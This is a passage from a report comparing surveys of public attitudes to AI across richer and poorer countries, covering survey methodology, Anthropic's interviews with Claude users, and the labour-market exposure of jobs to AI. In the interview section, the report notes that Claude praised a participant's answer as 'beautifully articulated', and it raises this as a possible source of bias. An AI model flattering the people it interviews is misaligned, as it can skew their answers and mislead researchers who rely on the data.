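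Flanders and Nungsari grouped the countries by their mix of profiles and their average values. In the group they call religious-traditional, 65.7% judged AI favourably, compared with 61.0% and 57.3% in the other two. Optimism about science was the best predictor of a favourable view, yet it was not high in the religious-traditional countries.

A made-up example shows how this apparent contradiction can arise. In one country, half the people have great faith in science. Of these, 70% think AI is good for humanity, compared with 45% of everyone else, so the national figure is about 58%. In a second country, only a third have great faith in science, but 75% of them and 61% of the rest think AI is good for humanity, so the national figure is about 66%. In both countries, people with great faith in science are more favourable to AI. The second country is more favourable overall because the rest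 of its people are more favourable than their counterparts in the first. Belief in science helps to predict which people within a country will like AI, but something else must explain why people in the religious-traditional countries like it more.

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, religious people were less hopeful about AI, while in the World Values Survey the religious-traditional countries were the most favourable. Both results can be true because the first compares individuals and the second compares countries, although the surveys' different dates and lists of countries may also explain some of the difference.

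Flanders and Nungsari grouped countries by values, so their results test the income gradient only indirectly. Religious and traditional values tend to be more common in poorer countries, so the higher figure for that group is consistent with a negative gradient. But the most and least favourable groups are only about eight points apart, compared with a 21-point gap between emerging and advanced economies in the 2025 Google survey. The comparison is rough because the questions and groupings differ, but the World Values Survey shows no sign of a divide that large.

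### What income can and can't account for

In most of these surveys, the countries and regions at the two extremes don't line up by income.

| Survey | Most wary or concerned | Most hopeful or least concerned |
|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | Eastern Africa | Eastern Asia |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2024 | Philippines | Japan and South Korea (driverless cars and surgery) |
| Pew, 2025 | United States, Italy | South Korea, India |
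| Gallup, 2026 | United States, Egypt, Palestine | China, Singapore, Kenya |

The most consistent difference is between East Asia and the West. It appears in the World Risk Poll of 2019 and again in Gallup's results seven years later. It can't be due to income, because South Korea and Singapore are as rich as many of the Western countries that worry most. But it can easily be mistaken for an income gradient, because most of the rich countries in international surveys are Western, so comparing rich countries with the rest partly compares the West with everywhere else.

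Income may still matter in addition to region. Pew's 2026 results show more concern in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, and the World Values Survey shows a weak pattern in the same direction. Separating the effect of income from that of region would require comparing richer and poorer countries within the same region, such as South Korea and the Philippines. In the 2024 survey of particular uses, Filipinos were more worried than South Koreans, which is the reverse of the income pattern.

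The best evidence for the poorest countries is still the 2021 World Risk Poll, in which people there expected more harm from AI than people elsewhere did. Most respondents had never used a chatbot at the time, so their answers may be out of date. Gallup's results from its remaining countries should show whether opinion has changed, if Gallup also publishes those results as shares of all adults.

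## Why the two kinds of survey disagree

In the 2025 Google survey, which used online panels almost everywhere, people in emerging economies were about 20 points more likely to lean towards excitement about AI than people in advanced ones. Surveys of whole populations have found a gap of a few points, no gap, or a gap in the other direction. The two kinds of survey reach different people, but they have also tended to ask different questions, run in different years, and treat people with no opinion differently. Any of these differences could cause the disagreement.

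### Coverage

If coverage is the cause, people who are offline should be less hopeful about AI than people who are online, and in 2021 they were. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2022) reports that 44% of people with internet access expected AI mostly to help people in their country, compared with 28% of those without. Schooling doesn't fully explain the gap. Among people with primary education or less, 34% were hopeful overall, but 43% of those with internet access were.

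Suppose the 44% for people online and the 28% for people offline applied in every country. A country with 30% of its people online would score 0.30 × 44 + 0.70 × 28 = 32.8%, and a country with 95% online would score 43.2%. An online panel would show 44% in both, so it would miss the ten-point gap but would not put the poorer country ahead.

The regional figures support the same conclusion. In Eastern Africa, where 29% of people had used the internet in the past month, 22% expected AI mostly to help, compared with 48% in Northern and Western Europe. If internet users in Eastern Africa were 16 points more hopeful than other people there, matching the worldwide difference, about 33% of a panel of typical internet users would have expected AI mostly to help, still well below the European figure. The true difference in Eastern Africa is probably smaller than 16 points, because part of the worldwide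 difference comes from China, where most people are online and unusually hopeful.

A panel can reverse the order only if its members in poorer countries are more hopeful than its members in rich ones. Who signs up could explain some of this difference, since panels in countries like India include many graduates. But when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted their online survey for age and education, the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained. Coverage explains why panels miss the low scores in poor countries, but it doesn't explain the high scores they record there.

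### People with no opinion

Missing opinions don't explain why poorer regions looked more pessimistic in the 2021 poll. In that poll, 38% of people without internet access had no opinion or didn't know, compared with 27% of those with access. But among people who chose "help" or "harm", 63% of those with access and 47% of those without it chose "help", so the gap is still 16 points. The same calculation gives 30% for Eastern Africa and 64% for Northern and Western Europe.

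Missing answers matter more in recent surveys. Poushter and colleagues' country figures for Pew's 2025 survey imply that an average of 12% of people in the nine middle-income countries didn't answer the question about excitement and concern, compared with 3% in the 16 high-income countries. India had the highest share of missing answers, at 26%.

In Pew's 2025 survey, an average of 32% of people in the middle-income countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 36% in the high-income ones. The gap is about five points before rounding, but under two if people who didn't answer are excluded. The share who were mainly excited averaged 16% in both groups, so excitement had no income gradient.

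In the World Values Survey, counting people who haven't heard of AI reverses the order of two groups of countries. Flanders and Nungsari report favourable views as a share of people who had a view. That share was 65.7% in their religious-traditional group (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) and 61.0% in the group that contains Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States. But about 17% of people in the first group had never heard of AI, compared with only about 6% in the second. Including them lowers the shares to roughly 54% and 57%.

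The new order is no more reliable than the old one, because national teams recorded these answers differently. The teams in Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody as unaware of AI. Counting "don't know" as having no view changes a country's share of people with a view by up to 32 points, so a three-point difference between groups means little.

### Habits of answering

Response style could make poorer countries look more hopeful on panels if people there are more likely to agree with statements or pick the ends of a scale. Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research*, compared 26 countries and linked both habits to features of national culture, such as collectivism. People also gave more extreme answers in their own language than in English. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response Styles in Marketing Research*, estimated that response styles accounted for about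 8% of the variation in scores across 11 European countries, and much more on some scales.

Researchers can correct for this by asking about both sides of an issue, so that a person who agrees with everything gets a neutral score. They can also measure how often someone agrees across many unrelated statements and adjust that person's other answers accordingly.

A third method uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate these people on the same scale they use for themselves, which shows what they mean by each point on it. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, but correcting for differences in how people used the scale reversed the order.

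Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI optimism between countries that makes this kind of correction. Flanders and Nungsari measured each person's values relative to their country's average, which removes national habits from those measures. They did not adjust each country's share of people with a favourable view of AI, and they say nobody has tested whether the questions work the same way across languages.

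The Melbourne survey allows a rough version of the first method, because it asked about both optimism and worry. Emerging economies were 21 points higher on optimism and 8 points lower on worry. Suppose response style adds the same amount, *s*, to both answers there, and the real differences are equal and opposite, *d* for optimism and −*d* for worry. Then *d* + *s* = 21 and −*d* + *s* = −8, which gives *s* = 6.5 and *d* = 14.5. On these assumptions, about a third of the gap in optimism comes from response style and two thirds is real.

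Ipsos's 2025 survey shows how much such a correction can matter. Far more Indians than Japanese said that AI products excited them. But subtracting the share who said the products made them nervous gives 0 points for India and 17 for Japan, which makes Japan look more positive. This probably overcorrects, since many Indians may really feel both excited and nervous.

A tendency to agree with any statement can't explain the 21-point gap in the Google survey, which gave people no statement to agree with. It also doesn't help explain low optimism in whole-population surveys of poor countries. People tend to be more agreeable when answering an interviewer in person than when answering on a screen, so interviewing people at home should have made those countries look more optimistic.

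### Wording

Two surveys of randomly recruited Americans in 2025 show how much wording can change the result. In June, 10% told Pew they were mainly excited about AI. A few months later, 33% leaned towards excitement in the Google survey, which had no neutral answer.

But wording can create a gradient only if it raises the figure more in poorer countries, which it may do. In India, 16% told Pew they were mainly excited, compared with 69% in the Google survey. Another 39% told Pew they were equally excited and concerned. Even if all of them had chosen excitement when made to pick, the total would be 55%. The remaining 14 points must come from something else, most likely the different samples and the many Indians who gave Pew no answer.

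Swedes ranked near the bottom of Ipsos's 2025 list for excitement about AI products, yet in Pew's survey 22% were mainly excited, and only Israel had a higher share. Poor coverage can't explain the difference, because nearly everyone in Sweden is online. Perhaps Swedes find "excited" too strong a word for a product, or perhaps they are less inclined to agree with statements in general. Either would make a rich country look less excited on Ipsos's question than on Pew's.

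The World Risk Poll's wording may have had the opposite effect. It described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Someone in Uganda who had never used a voice assistant may well have pictured a robot doing her job. Gallup's 2026 questions mention writing text and making images, which sound less threatening. Researchers would have to try both descriptions on similar people to learn how much the wording matters.

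### Before and after chatbots

Worldwide opinion of AI hardly changed between the World Risk Polls of 2019 and 2021, both taken before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In the countries that took part in both polls, the share of people expecting AI mostly to help fell from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting harm fell from 30% to 28%.

The table compares the 2021 poll with Pew's 2025 survey, both of which sampled whole populations. It leaves out people who gave a middle answer or no answer, and shows what share of the rest were hopeful.

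| Country | Expected mostly help, 2021 | Mainly excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 83% | 36% |
| South Korea | 82% | 58% |
| Sweden | 81% | 42% |
| Germany | 75% | 37% |
| United States | 48% | 17% |
| Kenya | About 30% at most | 35% |

People can expect AI to be helpful without being excited about it, so the figures should fall everywhere. They fell by 24 to 46 points in the five rich countries but not in Kenya. Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Germany were among the ten most hopeful countries in 2021, so some of their decline is unsurprising. Even so, rich countries have lost most of their large lead over Kenya. Coverage can't explain this, so either opinion changed after chatbots spread or the two questions work differently in Kenya.

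Differences in survey dates still can't explain why panels and whole-population surveys disagree. An eight-country study by Kelley and colleagues used online panels before 2020 and had already found more hope in developing countries. Dates also made little difference among the recent World Values Survey samples. Flanders and Nungsari found a correlation of only −0.08 between the timing of a country's interviews, in 2024 or 2025, and its share of favourable views.

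### Kenya from 2021 to 2026

Kenya's survey results seem to show a large shift in favor of AI. In 2021, 57% of Kenyans expected AI mostly to harm people in their country, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* puts the share who expected it to help at no more than 25%. Five years later, Gallup found that 87% had positive feelings about AI.

Pew's home interviews in early 2025 suggest that most of this difference comes from survey method. In that survey, 31% of Kenyans were mainly concerned, 43% were equally concerned and excited, and 17% were mainly excited. If the equally concerned and excited group had been made to choose and had split evenly, about 53% of Kenyans would have leaned towards concern, close to the 57% who expected harm in 2021. Kenyan opinion may therefore have changed little between 2021 and 2025.

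Kenya's figure rose from 17% in Pew's survey to 87% in Gallup's, little more than a year later. Pew's figure excludes people with mixed feelings, whom Gallup's can include. Adding them brings Pew's figure to 60%. Gallup also left out people who hadn't heard of AI, and in Pew's survey 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about it. If that share hadn't changed, Gallup's 87% would be about 44% of all Kenyan adults.

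Awareness has almost certainly risen since then, so 44% is now too low, and some Kenyans have probably become more hopeful. But they may be basing their views on little experience of AI. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that, on average across Gallup's 37 countries, 57% of people had never used AI.

The World Values Survey also covered Kenya. Flanders and Nungsari placed it with nine other countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru, in the group with the lowest share of favourable views. In that group, 57.3% of people who had a view were favourable. Neither Ipsos's 2025 monitor nor the Melbourne survey included Kenya, so the panels' results for sub-Saharan Africa come mainly from Nigeria and South Africa. In Pew's survey, 24% of Nigerians were concerned, a smaller share than among Kenyans.

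### Income or region?

Pew's 2025 figures allow a comparison of income with region. In the table, every country counts equally. Israel, with 21% mainly concerned and 29% mainly excited, doesn't fit any of the groups.

| Countries | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Australia, Canada, United Kingdom | 46% | 11% |
| Brazil, Argentina, Mexico | 41% | 12% |
| Nine other European countries | 37% | 16% |
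| Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey, Nigeria, India | 27% | 17% |
| Japan, South Korea | 22% | 19% |

In Pew's survey, the rich English-speaking countries (the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom) are the most concerned, but Latin America comes next, and the two rich East Asian countries are the least concerned. The four English-speaking countries account for more than half of the small gap in concern between the high-income and middle-income averages, which shrinks from about five points to about two without them.

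A pollster could get nearly any result from these data by choosing which countries to compare. Average concern was 20 points lower in India, Indonesia and Nigeria than in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. But it was 16 points higher in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico than in Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

Opinion in the 2021 World Risk Poll also follows region more closely than income. Northern America and Latin America differ greatly in income, but their views were nearly identical, with 33% and 30% expecting AI mostly to help and 34% in each expecting harm. Irish Tech News' *Oxford Internet Institute* reports that Oxford researchers who analysed the 2019 poll described the divide as one between West and East. The 2021 results don't fit that description perfectly, because Northern and Western Europe was the second most hopeful region, after Eastern Asia.

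Newer polls often show a pattern that income could explain. In one reported by GZERO Media (2026), people in the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. People in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil had the most positive views. The five most negative countries are all rich, but they are also all Western, so either income or being Western could explain the ranking.

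Pew's 25 countries are too few to separate income from region well. Region explains the results better than income does, since it can account for South Korea and Brazil, where income predicts the wrong result.

### How much of the gradient is real

Fairly strong evidence suggests that the kind of educated internet users who join online panels in countries such as India and Nigeria expect more good from AI than similar people in Europe and North America. The difference remains after adjusting for age and education, and it also appears in questions that don't ask people to agree with a statement. After a rough allowance for response style, perhaps 15 points of the roughly 20-point difference are real.

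For whole adult populations, there is moderate evidence of a small difference between high-income and middle-income countries, and it shows up more in concern about AI than in excitement. Based on the 2025 figures, a difference of zero to five points seems most likely. Pew's 2026 survey makes zero less likely because it again found more concern in high-income countries. Some of the difference is probably specific to English-speaking countries rather than shared by rich countries in general.

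In 2021, people in the poorest countries were less optimistic about AI than people in rich ones. That finding is probably somewhat out of date, but there is no good evidence that people in the poorest countries are now more optimistic.

Even the real part of the gradient may not be specific to AI. Gallup Pakistan's *A Divided World Looks to 2026* (2026) describes a survey in which Gallup International, a network of pollsters unconnected with Gallup, asked people how they felt about the year ahead. The question didn't mention AI, but the survey still found optimism in the Global South and anxiety in the West. Someone who expects next year to be better will probably expect good things from a new technology too.

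## Interviews with AI users: what people in richer and poorer countries hope for and fear

Two people who tell a pollster that AI excites them may hope for different things, such as starting a business without a bank loan or getting home in time for dinner. The largest attempt to hear what people mean is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to talk about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so, in 70 languages.

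Everyone interviewed had already chosen to use AI, so the interviews can't show what people in any country think on average. They are better evidence of what AI users in richer and poorer places want from it and what bothers them about it.

### How Claude interviewed its users

People whose accounts were at least two weeks old saw a pop-up inviting them to take part, as Anthropic (2025) explained when it launched the tool. The interviewer was a version of Claude instructed to ask a fixed list of questions and write follow-up questions based on the answers. An interview took 10 to 15 minutes.

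One participant posted a copy of their interview with Claude online as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude began by asking what the participant had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It asked two follow-up questions about why that mattered to them. Claude next asked about a time when AI had brought that vision closer, and only then whether AI might develop in ways that went against it. It also praised the participant's answers, calling one "beautifully articulated".

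The question about concerns came after the participant had spent much of the conversation describing a hope and a success. It also tied concerns to that hope, so unrelated worries could easily go unmentioned. This participant almost left out their most personal worry. A chatbot had once made a period of stress and illness worse for them, but they mentioned this only when Claude asked at the end if they had anything to add.

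Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes first may have made the interviews more positive. Everyone got the questions in the same order, so the order alone can't explain differences between regions. It could contribute to them if people in some places are more inclined to stay positive after discussing their hopes.

Claude also read the transcripts. It recorded each person's main hope and every concern they raised, and rated their overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7. 67% of interviewees were rated 5 or more, which Anthropic counts as positive. The regional figures for "negative" sentiment average 33%, so they almost certainly include people with a neutral rating of 4.

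Anthropic, which makes Claude, designed the study, and Claude asked the questions, scored the answers and picked out quotations for staff to review. If speakers of one language express mild approval more warmly than speakers of another, Claude may rate them as more positive even when their opinions are the same. Human coders could measure that error by rating a sample of transcripts in each language.

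Divy Thakkar, a researcher at Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, objected instead that a human interviewer takes time to build trust and leaves room for people to reflect and contradict themselves, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*.

A small experiment gives some idea of how much is lost without a human interviewer. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The model asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more. Two coders rated how specific a sample of the answers was on a five-point scale and found no clear difference, although with so few students there could be a real difference of up to three quarters of a point. The students talked about getting help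 with their studies, so the experiment doesn't tell us whether people speak more favourably about AI when an AI interviews them.

### Attitudes by region

Anthropic groups its interviewees by region, which is only a rough guide to national income.

| Region | Interviewees | Neutral or negative about AI | Concerned about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
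| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Central Asia | Several hundred | 31.1% | 15.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
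| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The five most negative regions are broadly the richest. Among the other seven, sentiment doesn't follow income closely. Latin America is much richer than South Asia but was less negative, while Sub-Saharan Africa, the poorest region, was the least negative.

People in Sub-Saharan Africa were also the most likely to voice no concerns, at 18%, compared with 17% in South and Central Asia, 9% in Western Europe and 8% in North America.

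IEEE ComSoc reports that the economist Ilan Strauss criticised Anthropic for publishing no confidence intervals. A rough calculation suggests that chance isn't the main problem. If the interviewees were a random sample of Claude's users, the margin of error would be about two points for Sub-Saharan Africa and less than one for Western Europe, while the gap between the two regions is 11 points. Central Asia's figure is much less certain, with a margin of four or five points.

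In most surveys of whole populations, East Asians were among the most hopeful people in the world, but in these interviews they were, surprisingly, only about as hopeful as North Americans. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, where Gallup found the most positive feelings about AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because Japan and South Korea were also among the least concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey. Among Claude's users, the divide is between richer and poorer regions, not between East and West.

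The divide is fairly small. About 35% of interviewees in the five richer regions were neutral or negative about AI, compared with about 28% in the other seven. By comparison, the gap between advanced and emerging economies in the 2025 Google survey was 21 points.

Pessimists in rich countries may have been less likely to use Claude, which would have narrowed the gap among interviewees. About 65% of North American interviewees were positive about AI, roughly twice the share of Americans who leaned towards excitement in the Google survey. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 76% of interviewees were positive, close to the 80% of Nigerians who leaned towards excitement in that survey. The measures differ too much for exact comparison, and the Nigerian figure comes from an online panel. Still, the views of Claude users and other survey respondents seem to differ more in North America than in Sub-Saharan Africa,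 so the seven-point gap is a poor guide to the gap between whole populations.

Concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's overall sentiment, but it can't directly account for most of the difference between regions. In Western Europe 22.5% of people raised it, compared with 18.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa, a difference of 4.3 points. Even if raising it took a person's likelihood of being neutral or negative from zero to 100% in both regions, that difference would explain only 4.3 points of the 11.4-point gap in sentiment. A more plausible increase of 30 points would explain about 1.3. Most of the gap must come from other things, or from Africans who worry about jobs being less negative about AI than Europeans who do.

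Job worries may predict sentiment well because they divide people more than other worries do. Hopes of economic gain and fears of displacement went together less often than any other pair that Anthropic measured. By contrast, people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

### Opportunity and a crowded life

Worldwide, about 19% of interviewees hoped mainly to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI, making this the most common main hope. It was popular nearly everywhere, but the regions differed more in their next most common hopes.

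Starting a business with AI appealed most to people in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. They described AI as a way to start a company without the money, staff and infrastructure it would normally need. An entrepreneur in Uganda said that for someone from Africa "getting funding is very difficult". Another, in Cameroon, said "I can't afford many failures". That entrepreneur had used AI to work at a professional level in cybersecurity, design, marketing and project management at the same time.

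Learning was the main hope of 14% of interviewees in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. They spoke of teacher shortages and the cost of education. "My professor teaches 60 people and won't entertain many questions," said a student in India, who could ask AI even the "dumb ones" at two in the morning.

In North America and Oceania, unusually many people wanted AI to help them manage their lives. One American healthcare professional was caring for dying parents while making decisions at work that deeply affected other people. A software engineer in Denmark used to be highly creative but was now "massively time-short".

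East Asians were the most likely to hope for personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%). They often linked money to family duty, such as paying for their parents' retirement.

These are differences of emphasis. Even in Central Asia, 86% of people had a main hope other than learning, and Claude could record only one main hope per person. Some of the quotations also don't fit the regional pattern. A software engineer in Mexico was glad to leave work in time to pick up the children from school, while a healthcare worker living in an American homeless shelter used AI to plan a marketing business and hoped to buy a house. A person's own circumstances can matter as much as their country's income, and regional totals don't separate the two effects.

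Hopes for learning also stood out in a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 by the charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026), which three of the researchers also published in The Conversation, describes the survey as covering ten countries in Africa and South Asia, with the United Kingdom for comparison. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports responses from more than 65 countries, with those eleven supplying the most.

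Restless Development doesn't say in its summary how the team recruited people. It describes them as mainly urban. Most had finished high school or university, and about two thirds used AI every day. Pew had found a year earlier that about half of adults in Kenya, one of the ten countries, had heard nothing about AI, so these young people are hardly typical either.

More than 70% of respondents in lower-income countries expected AI to bring them better education. Across the whole survey, half expected it to improve their work and economic prospects within five years, but only 14% were earning money directly from it. In each country, between 32% and 50% were concerned about its effect on their future income. In every African country surveyed except Nigeria, more than half said expensive data limited their access, while British respondents were more likely to hold back from using AI for ethical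 reasons.

### Reliability, jobs and control

Anthropic's interviewees worried most about AI being unreliable (27%), about jobs and the economy (22%) and about people losing control over their own decisions (22%). These were the top concerns in nearly every region. An employee in Brazil had to take photographs to convince an AI that it was wrong.

The regions diverge on concerns lower down the list. Weak laws and oversight concerned 18% of people in North America and 19% in Oceania, compared with 15% worldwide. Western Europeans stood out for their concern about surveillance and privacy, which 17% mentioned. In East Asia only 7% mentioned surveillance, while 18% feared that relying on AI would weaken people's thinking. One South Korean felt ashamed of getting excellent grades by memorising an AI's answers.

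People in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America generally raised fewer concerns than people in rich countries, but a larger share of their concerns was about reliability and jobs. As the table shows, they still mentioned jobs less often than people in rich countries did.

They may also care who controls AI without mentioning it, because people answer an open question with only what comes to mind during a short conversation. When the youth survey asked about particular concerns, daily users worried most about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Stuff, which also carried the researchers' article, reports that respondents overwhelmingly wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules.

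Indians wanted a larger role for government than Americans did in setting rules for AI wearables, such as smart glasses, in a deliberative poll that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta (*Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*). In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of the public reads balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups before giving its views. This one included 300 Americans and 250 Indians. Both groups wanted users to control when the devices record. Americans preferred to let workplaces and schools set their own rules, while Indians also saw a significant role for government there and slightly preferred government rules in public places.

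Another complaint from poorer countries is that AI is built for people elsewhere. Some young people in the 2026 survey called AI tools "Americanised". A student in Zimbabwe pointed out that developers train them on the world's major languages and not on Shona, and a Ugandan said that AI could barely spell in Luganda.

The wish for AI that fits local culture also appears in richer countries. In November 2025 the Stanford lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that people in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture, and wanted agents to ask them about it instead of guessing from their location or language. They also wanted safeguards for medical or financial tasks, such as a final say before an agent acts.

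### Anthropic's explanations

Anthropic suggests several reasons why its interviewees in lower- and middle-income countries were more positive. Claude's users are probably early adopters, who get more excited about new technology. People in emerging economies tend to see new technology as "a ladder up rather than a threat". Interviewees there were less concerned about jobs and the economy. AI has spread less in these regions, so losing a job to it may feel abstract to people who haven't yet seen it in their daily work, especially if they have more pressing money problems. Separating these explanations would take labour data and comparisons within countries, which the interviews don't provide.

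## Labour data and field trials: exposure to AI and expected gains

Labour statistics and experiments can test two explanations for the income gradient without relying on attitude surveys. One is that rich countries have more of the office work that AI can do, so more people there feel threatened. The other is that people in poorer countries have more to gain, because AI can give them services they lack, such as tutoring or medical advice.

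### Building an exposure score

Exposure is the share of a worker's or a country's tasks that AI could do or assist with. To score an occupation, economists break it into tasks or abilities, judge how well AI can handle each one, and average the results. A country's score is the average across all its workers.

*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) starts from an index that matches AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, to the abilities each American occupation requires. On the paper's scale of 0 to 100, dancers score 0, roofers 10, bus drivers about 50, payroll clerks 95 and financial managers 100.

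A high exposure score doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker. A payroll clerk with a score of 95, whose software does most of the job, might become redundant or might handle the pay of twice as many people.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, began with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. It asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of these tasks. Experts reviewed the answers, and a statistical model trained on the reviewed answers scored the remaining tasks.

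*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines the ILO's scores with employment figures for 141 countries. A country's exposure is the average score across its workers, Σ(c × e) / Σc, where c is the number of people in an occupation and e is that occupation's score. Suppose office jobs score 0.45 and manual jobs 0.15. A country with 60% of its workers in offices and the rest in manual jobs would score 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.33, and a country with 10% in offices would score 0.18.

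### Exposure by income group

Exposure rises with national income on all these measures. The table shows Demombynes and colleagues' averages for 25 countries next to the ILO's 2025 estimates, as quoted in *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026). Both use the World Bank's income groups.

| Income group | Average exposure, 0 to 100 (Demombynes and colleagues) | Share of jobs exposed (ILO) |
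|---|---|---|
| Low | 37 | 11% |
| Lower middle | 44 | 20% |
| Upper middle | 49 | 25% |
| High | 62 | 34% |

Demombynes and colleagues had data for only two high-income countries, the United States and Chile, so their figure for high-income countries mostly reflects the United States. Gmyrek and colleagues made their own estimates from more detailed surveys and found a slightly smaller gap between rich and poor countries, with about 32% of jobs exposed in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones.

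Countries differ in their exposure to AI mostly because they differ in the share of people who work in offices. Murugan and colleagues found that managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of workers in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Their exposure scores run from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance industry. The share of office workers accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between countries, and national income for 77%.

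Even within farming, the work and its exposure to AI differ between countries. Demombynes and colleagues put the average exposure of agricultural workers at 41 in the United States and 27 in low-income countries. Nearly half of the American workers are classed as production managers, while many of those in low-income countries are subsistence farmers or farm labourers.

People with the same job title may do different work. In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) used surveys that ask workers how often they send emails, read manuals, fill in spreadsheets or write code. They had this data for 53 countries and predicted scores for 55 more. Based on job titles alone, the least developed countries were about 0.5 standard deviations less exposed to AI than the United States. (The standard deviation measures how much exposure varies among American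 workers.) When the tasks workers do were counted, the gap widened to about 0.8.

Computer use at work is the main reason exposure to AI varies between countries. A manager who keeps accounts in a paper ledger has less work that AI could take over than one who uses Excel. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute between 24% and 45% of the variation to differences in computer use. Many workers in the poorest countries couldn't use AI in any case, because they have no electricity. Demombynes and colleagues estimate that this is true of about 41% of workers in low-income countries.

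Gmyrek and colleagues also separate jobs that AI might automate from jobs where it would mainly help the worker. Jobs of the second kind are spread fairly evenly across countries, while those at risk of automation are concentrated in rich ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. According to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), the report estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, and that the risk is more than three times as high in high-income countries.

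### Are exposed people more worried?

People in rich countries therefore have more reason to fear for office jobs. Murugan and colleagues suggest that this may be why they are less hopeful about AI. They point out that women, who tend to be less positive about AI, are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries where they could compare the two. But they didn't test the idea against opinion data.

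They do cite one piece of direct evidence. Massenkoff and Huang, two researchers at Anthropic, analysed the company's interviews with 81,000 Claude users and found that people in more exposed occupations were more likely to worry about losing work to AI.

Most of the other evidence about individuals goes against this explanation. Better-educated workers are more exposed to AI in every income group, yet Pew found that people with less education were generally more concerned. Economics Observatory reports that in every country Pew surveyed in 2025, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece the figures were 59% and 18%. Yet many of the older group have retired or soon will, so they have less to lose at work than a 25-year-old.

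A defender of the exposure explanation could reply that people worry about their children's jobs, or jobs in their country, as well as their own. A Greek pensioner, for example, may have read a lot about AI and unemployment. If people do worry in this way, the exposure of the whole economy matters more than a person's own, and people in the most exposed economies should be the most pessimistic about AI.

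Singapore is a serious problem for this reply. Murugan and colleagues give it a score of 0.37, level with Luxembourg at the top of their list, and almost three quarters of its workers have office jobs. Yet Singaporeans were among the most positive people in Gallup's survey. Denmark doesn't fit well either. *What is Work For?* (2026) covers four countries, including Britain and India, and found that Danish workers were the least afraid that AI would replace them. In the same survey, 27% of Indian respondents named automation as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade.

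Fear of replacement was also high in India in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's 21-country survey. AIgazine's *AI Job Replacement Fears Around the Globe* reports that 36% of Indians, 31% of Pakistanis and 20% of Kenyans thought AI would definitely replace their jobs, compared with 18% of Americans, 8% of Britons and 5% of Japanese. If fear of replacement explained pessimism about AI, Indians should be among the most pessimistic people in the world.

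The Indian answers make more sense given who takes online surveys. India as a whole has little exposure to AI because so many Indians farm, but most of the Indians in the Melbourne survey were graduates, who tend to have exposed jobs everywhere. Demombynes and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the best-educated workers in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 82% in lower middle-income countries and 90% in high-income ones.

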